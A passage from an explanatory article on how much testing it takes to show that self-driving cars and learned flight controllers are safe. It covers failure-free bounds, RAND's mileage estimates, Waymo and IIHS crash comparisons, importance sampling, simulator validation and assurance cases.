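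The bound falls from 0.03 failures per hour after 100 hours without a failure to 0.0003, or one failure in about 3,300 hours, after 10,000 such hours. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the usual aim for safety-critical software, a single vehicle would have to run without failure for more than 340,000 years. A single failure in a test of *T* hours raises the bound from 3/*T* to about 4.7/*T*.

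### When hours are not equal

The formula assumes that failure is equally likely in every hour, so the bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. For example, the imagined jet's failure-free record at a desert range was a poor guide to how often it would fail at a cloudy one.

The hours also have to be independent. If 100 cars with the same model each drive for 100 hours in the same dry week, they log 10,000 hours but cover only one week of weather, and the team learns nothing about whether the model fails in fog.

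Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. Even if none of those trips had involved a serious accident, the resulting upper bound of one serious accident in about 17,000 trips would have been little use for estimating the risk to a person crossing away from a crosswalk at night. To estimate that risk, the team needed to know how many of the trips had included such a person.

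Retraining violates the assumption that the system stays the same. The Department of Defense suggests using records from several versions to fit growth curves, which plot measures such as incorrect decisions or losses of control against time and are used to predict when the system will be good enough. But most of these models don't account for changes in the environment. The car that learned to drive on a Chinese campus needed fewer and fewer takeovers until it met more traffic, so a curve fitted to its early progress would have predicted too few takeovers later.

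### RAND's calculation for roads

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no more deadly than human drivers. The table also includes RAND's results for injuries and crashes, which are far more common.

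| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', from a failure-free record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

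The last row also allows a one-in-five chance that the test fails to show the fleet is safer when it really is. If the fleet were only 5 per cent safer, the distance needed to show a difference in deaths would rise to 215 billion miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. One death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before releasing their cars. The human death rate used for comparison also changes as drivers and their cars change. In the United States, it was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

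### The driverless record in 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance RAND calculated. It took a fleet of thousands to drive that far, and Waymo had to put those cars into service before it had the mileage.

Reaching 275 million miles will not settle whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, because Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, RAND's rate covers every kind of American road, and Waymo has changed its software along the way. The comparison is much more informative about injuries. Waymo's cars had three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, or 0.01 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same cities was 0.21, which would mean about 58 crashes over the same distance. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since even the upper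 bound on Waymo's rate is only about 0.03 per million miles.

The advantage varies by type of crash. These are Waymo's figures for crashes in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

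An average this good can still hide a specific fault. The same fleet kept driving past stopped school buses, which is dangerous but barely affects a crash rate until a car hits a child.

### Which human drivers?

Waymo has had so few serious crashes that most of the remaining doubt concerns the human figures. Waymo has to report even minor contact, while many human drivers never report a crash to the police. Waymo therefore assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers, but its advantage would fall from 82 to about 74 per cent.

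Waymo also weights the figures for human drivers towards the districts where its cars drive most, which is fair because crowded streets have more crashes. It cannot do the same for time of day, because the public mileage data are yearly averages.

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is the right comparison for judging whether robotaxis would reduce injuries in today's traffic. It is too easy a test for a passenger who would otherwise ride with a sober taxi driver, or for judging whether a robotaxi meets Britain's standard of a "careful and competent" driver. Waymo says that no public data on taxi or ride-hailing drivers' crashes and mileage cover enough kinds of crash to compare robotaxis with those drivers.

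### Who does the analysis?

Until recently, much of the evidence came from Waymo, which has an interest in the result, though its methods have passed peer review and it publishes the data behind them. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published its own study, *Rise of the machines*. The researchers read descriptions of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They put Waymo's rate of such crashes 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the rates were 1.28 per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

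That is valuable support from outside the company, but it rests on only 64 driverless crashes, so it matters which crashes the researchers judged reportable. If they had counted twice as many, Waymo's advantage would have been 37 per cent. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that Waymo's rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, partly because of the small sample, and that nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that empty cars make injuries less likely, and that during the study period the cars did not use freeways, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen.

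The choice of measure can make a large difference. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35 per cent fewer crashes, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. Both figures can be right because they cover different periods and kinds of crash. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that differences between cities may reflect inconsistent decisions about which crashes are reportable.

The study was also not fully independent, since Waymo supplied its own mileage figures. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", and the institute asked for better federal monitoring. Shortly before the study came out, Washington (2026) reported in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that the insurers' association NAMIC wanted credible claims data, including the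 cause of each loss and the cost of repairs. Such data would reduce the reliance on police reports, though people don't claim for every crash either.

### Learning from near misses

Few developers can drive 271 million miles, and no test range could supply the flying equivalent. Near misses are more common than collisions, so a team can measure their rate much sooner. If the imagined jet comes within 50 metres of a simulated leader 30 times in 3,000 hours and never hits it, the team knows the rate of close passes, about one in 100 hours, to within roughly a third. The lack of collisions shows only that they happen less than about once in 1,000 hours.

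To predict collisions from close passes, the team has to know what share of close passes would end in a collision. If the share is one in 100, the jet would collide about once in 10,000 hours, but the test provides little evidence for that share, which may also change after retraining. A controller that estimates distance badly will probably have many close passes before it hits anything, while one that sometimes fails to detect the leader may fly normally until it collides. Close passes are therefore useful for finding faults and comparing similar versions, but a low count is only weak evidence that the controller won't fail suddenly.

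### Testing hard cases on purpose

A team can also test difficult situations far more often than they would occur in service, then correct for the difference. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each run gets a weight:

weight = frequency in service ÷ frequency in the test.

Suppose the jet's hard case is a leader banking in front of a bright cloud, which the team expects in one of every 1,000 pursuits. The team simulates 1,000 pursuits and includes the hard case in half of them.

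| Pursuit | Frequency in service | Frequency in the test | Weight | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 500 | 10 |
| Ordinary | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 500 | 0 |

The jet failed in 1 per cent of the test runs. To estimate the failure rate in service, the team adds up the weights of the failed runs and divides by the number of runs:

(10 × 0.002 + 0 × 1.998) / 1,000 = 0.00002.

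That is one failure in 50,000 pursuits. With pursuits chosen at random, the team would have needed about 500,000 to see ten failures.

The estimate depends directly on the assumed frequency of the hard case. If bright clouds turn up in one pursuit in 100, the true failure rate is ten times higher than estimated, or one in 5,000. More test runs would not correct this error, because it comes from the weather forecast. An adversary who discovered the weakness could make the hard case as common as possible.

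The ordinary runs are an even larger source of uncertainty. One failure among them would have raised the estimate about a hundredfold. The 500 clean runs support only an upper bound of 0.006, so the jet could still fail in as many as one in 170 ordinary pursuits. Importance sampling gives a good estimate of the risk from hard cases the team has identified, but it can't replace the long record needed to rule out failures elsewhere.

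Calculating the result for a range of frequencies is a sensible precaution. The National Academies recommend a similar approach to training, with data sets that divide a task into scenarios and include how much harm each could cause. Developers would then try to keep the risk acceptable however often each scenario occurs.

### Checking the simulator

The jet's 1,000 pursuits took place in simulation, so the result depends on the simulator's accuracy. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes using a fast, simple simulator to search for likely failures and a slow, accurate one to check them. Results from the accurate simulator are then used to correct the simple one. In early trials in a simplified grid world, this method found more failures with fewer runs of the accurate simulator. But both simulators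 can have the same error, so the team still has to compare them with live runs.

Suppose the simulator predicts that the jet fails in 2 per cent of hard pursuits. The team should then expect about one failure in 50 hard live pursuits behind a simulated leader. Five failures would be strong evidence that the simulator is too optimistic, since that would happen by chance less than once in 200 such series if its prediction were correct. No failures would be reassuring but would still be consistent with a true rate of 6 per cent, three times the prediction.

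The team learns much more by comparing measurements, such as the closest distance on each run, with the simulator's predictions. If the jet passes 15 metres closer than predicted on all 50 successful runs, the simulator has a serious error.

### Assurance cases

No single method here can show that a learned system is safe, so developers combine them in an assurance case, a broader form of safety case that can also cover security and reliability. The company might claim that its jet can follow a crewed aircraft at 300 metres in daylight without endangering the pilot. It would divide that claim into smaller ones, such as that the monitor can always act in time and that the controller seldom triggers it, and support each with calculations, simulations or flights.

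The Department of Defense also wants developers to look for "defeaters", meaning reasons a claim might be false. For example, if the monitor and controller share an altimeter, one fault could defeat both claims. For learned components, the department points to AMLAS, a published process for building such cases.

The main objection to safety cases is that a persuasive argument can still be wrong. The developer usually writes the argument, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate how confident to be in it as a whole. If ten claims are independent and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only about 60 per cent, and in practice the claims are rarely independent. The National Academies add that a safety case works only if the system operates in conditions like those its designers considered.

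Supporters of safety cases can reply that a range commander has to combine the evidence somehow, and that a written argument exposes assumptions engineers would otherwise leave unstated. This reply is convincing if independent reviewers have the time and knowledge to challenge the case. Later experience can also test the case. Waymo, for example, uses a safety case to decide whether its software is ready, then checks that judgement against its crash record.

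### Certification for limited tasks

A developer can also make a narrower claim. In task-based certification, officials approve a system for particular tasks and add others as evidence accumulates, much as a pilot earns one qualification at a time. The jet might first be approved to follow a cooperative leader in clear daylight. The failure-free bound is then more useful, because 3,000 hours of daylight pursuit without a failure are representative of the approved task.

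Bakirtzis (2022) compares the approach to American drug regulation, which allows limited uses under close supervision before broader ones. The comparison supports approval in stages, but developers may retrain a controller between stages, whereas a drug's formula stays the same. IDA's *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* recommends a licensing scheme for systems that change, because testing them exhaustively is impractical. In American civil aviation, the FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) also focuses on tasks. It proposes four categories of automation for setting requirements, based on which tasks the aircraft does and how far it automates them.

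Critics can object that real conditions go beyond a task's description. The Navy's resupply helicopter landed well among plastic cases, then rejected landing areas because of shrubs. A learned system may not even detect that it is operating outside the conditions for which officials approved it.

Officials can partly answer this objection by choosing limits that people or simple equipment can check, such as daylight, height and distance from the leader. "Clear weather" is harder to enforce, and "a cooperative leader" depends on another pilot. Limited approval is therefore most convincing on a range, where staff can stop the test when conditions change.

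### Evidence that is still missing

The National Academies' 2025 research agenda identifies gaps that more hours of testing alone would not fill. Mathematical methods can prove that small changes to an image won't alter a network's answer, but researchers had mostly tried them on simple pictures and on networks much smaller than the perception models vehicles need. A change in the weather is also much harder to describe mathematically than a slight change to pixels.

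Most tests measure a model's accuracy in isolation, and few methods exist for evaluating it inside a finished vehicle. The agenda distinguishes reliability in expected conditions, robustness to slightly unusual ones, and resilience, the ability to cope or recover when something unexpected happens. The jet might need reliability to follow its leader on a clear day, robustness to follow it in haze, and resilience to keep following after losing sight of it. Researchers have concentrated on reliability, recently turned to robustness, and largely neglected resilience.

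Few public data sets exist for safety-critical tasks, and there is no general way to check how certain a system should be about complicated predictions, such as the paths of all the vehicles around it. The National Academies suggest that collecting data safely may require specialised test ranges or highly accurate simulations. A range that recorded the conditions of each run and every near miss could supply some of the evidence missing from a count of failure-free hours.
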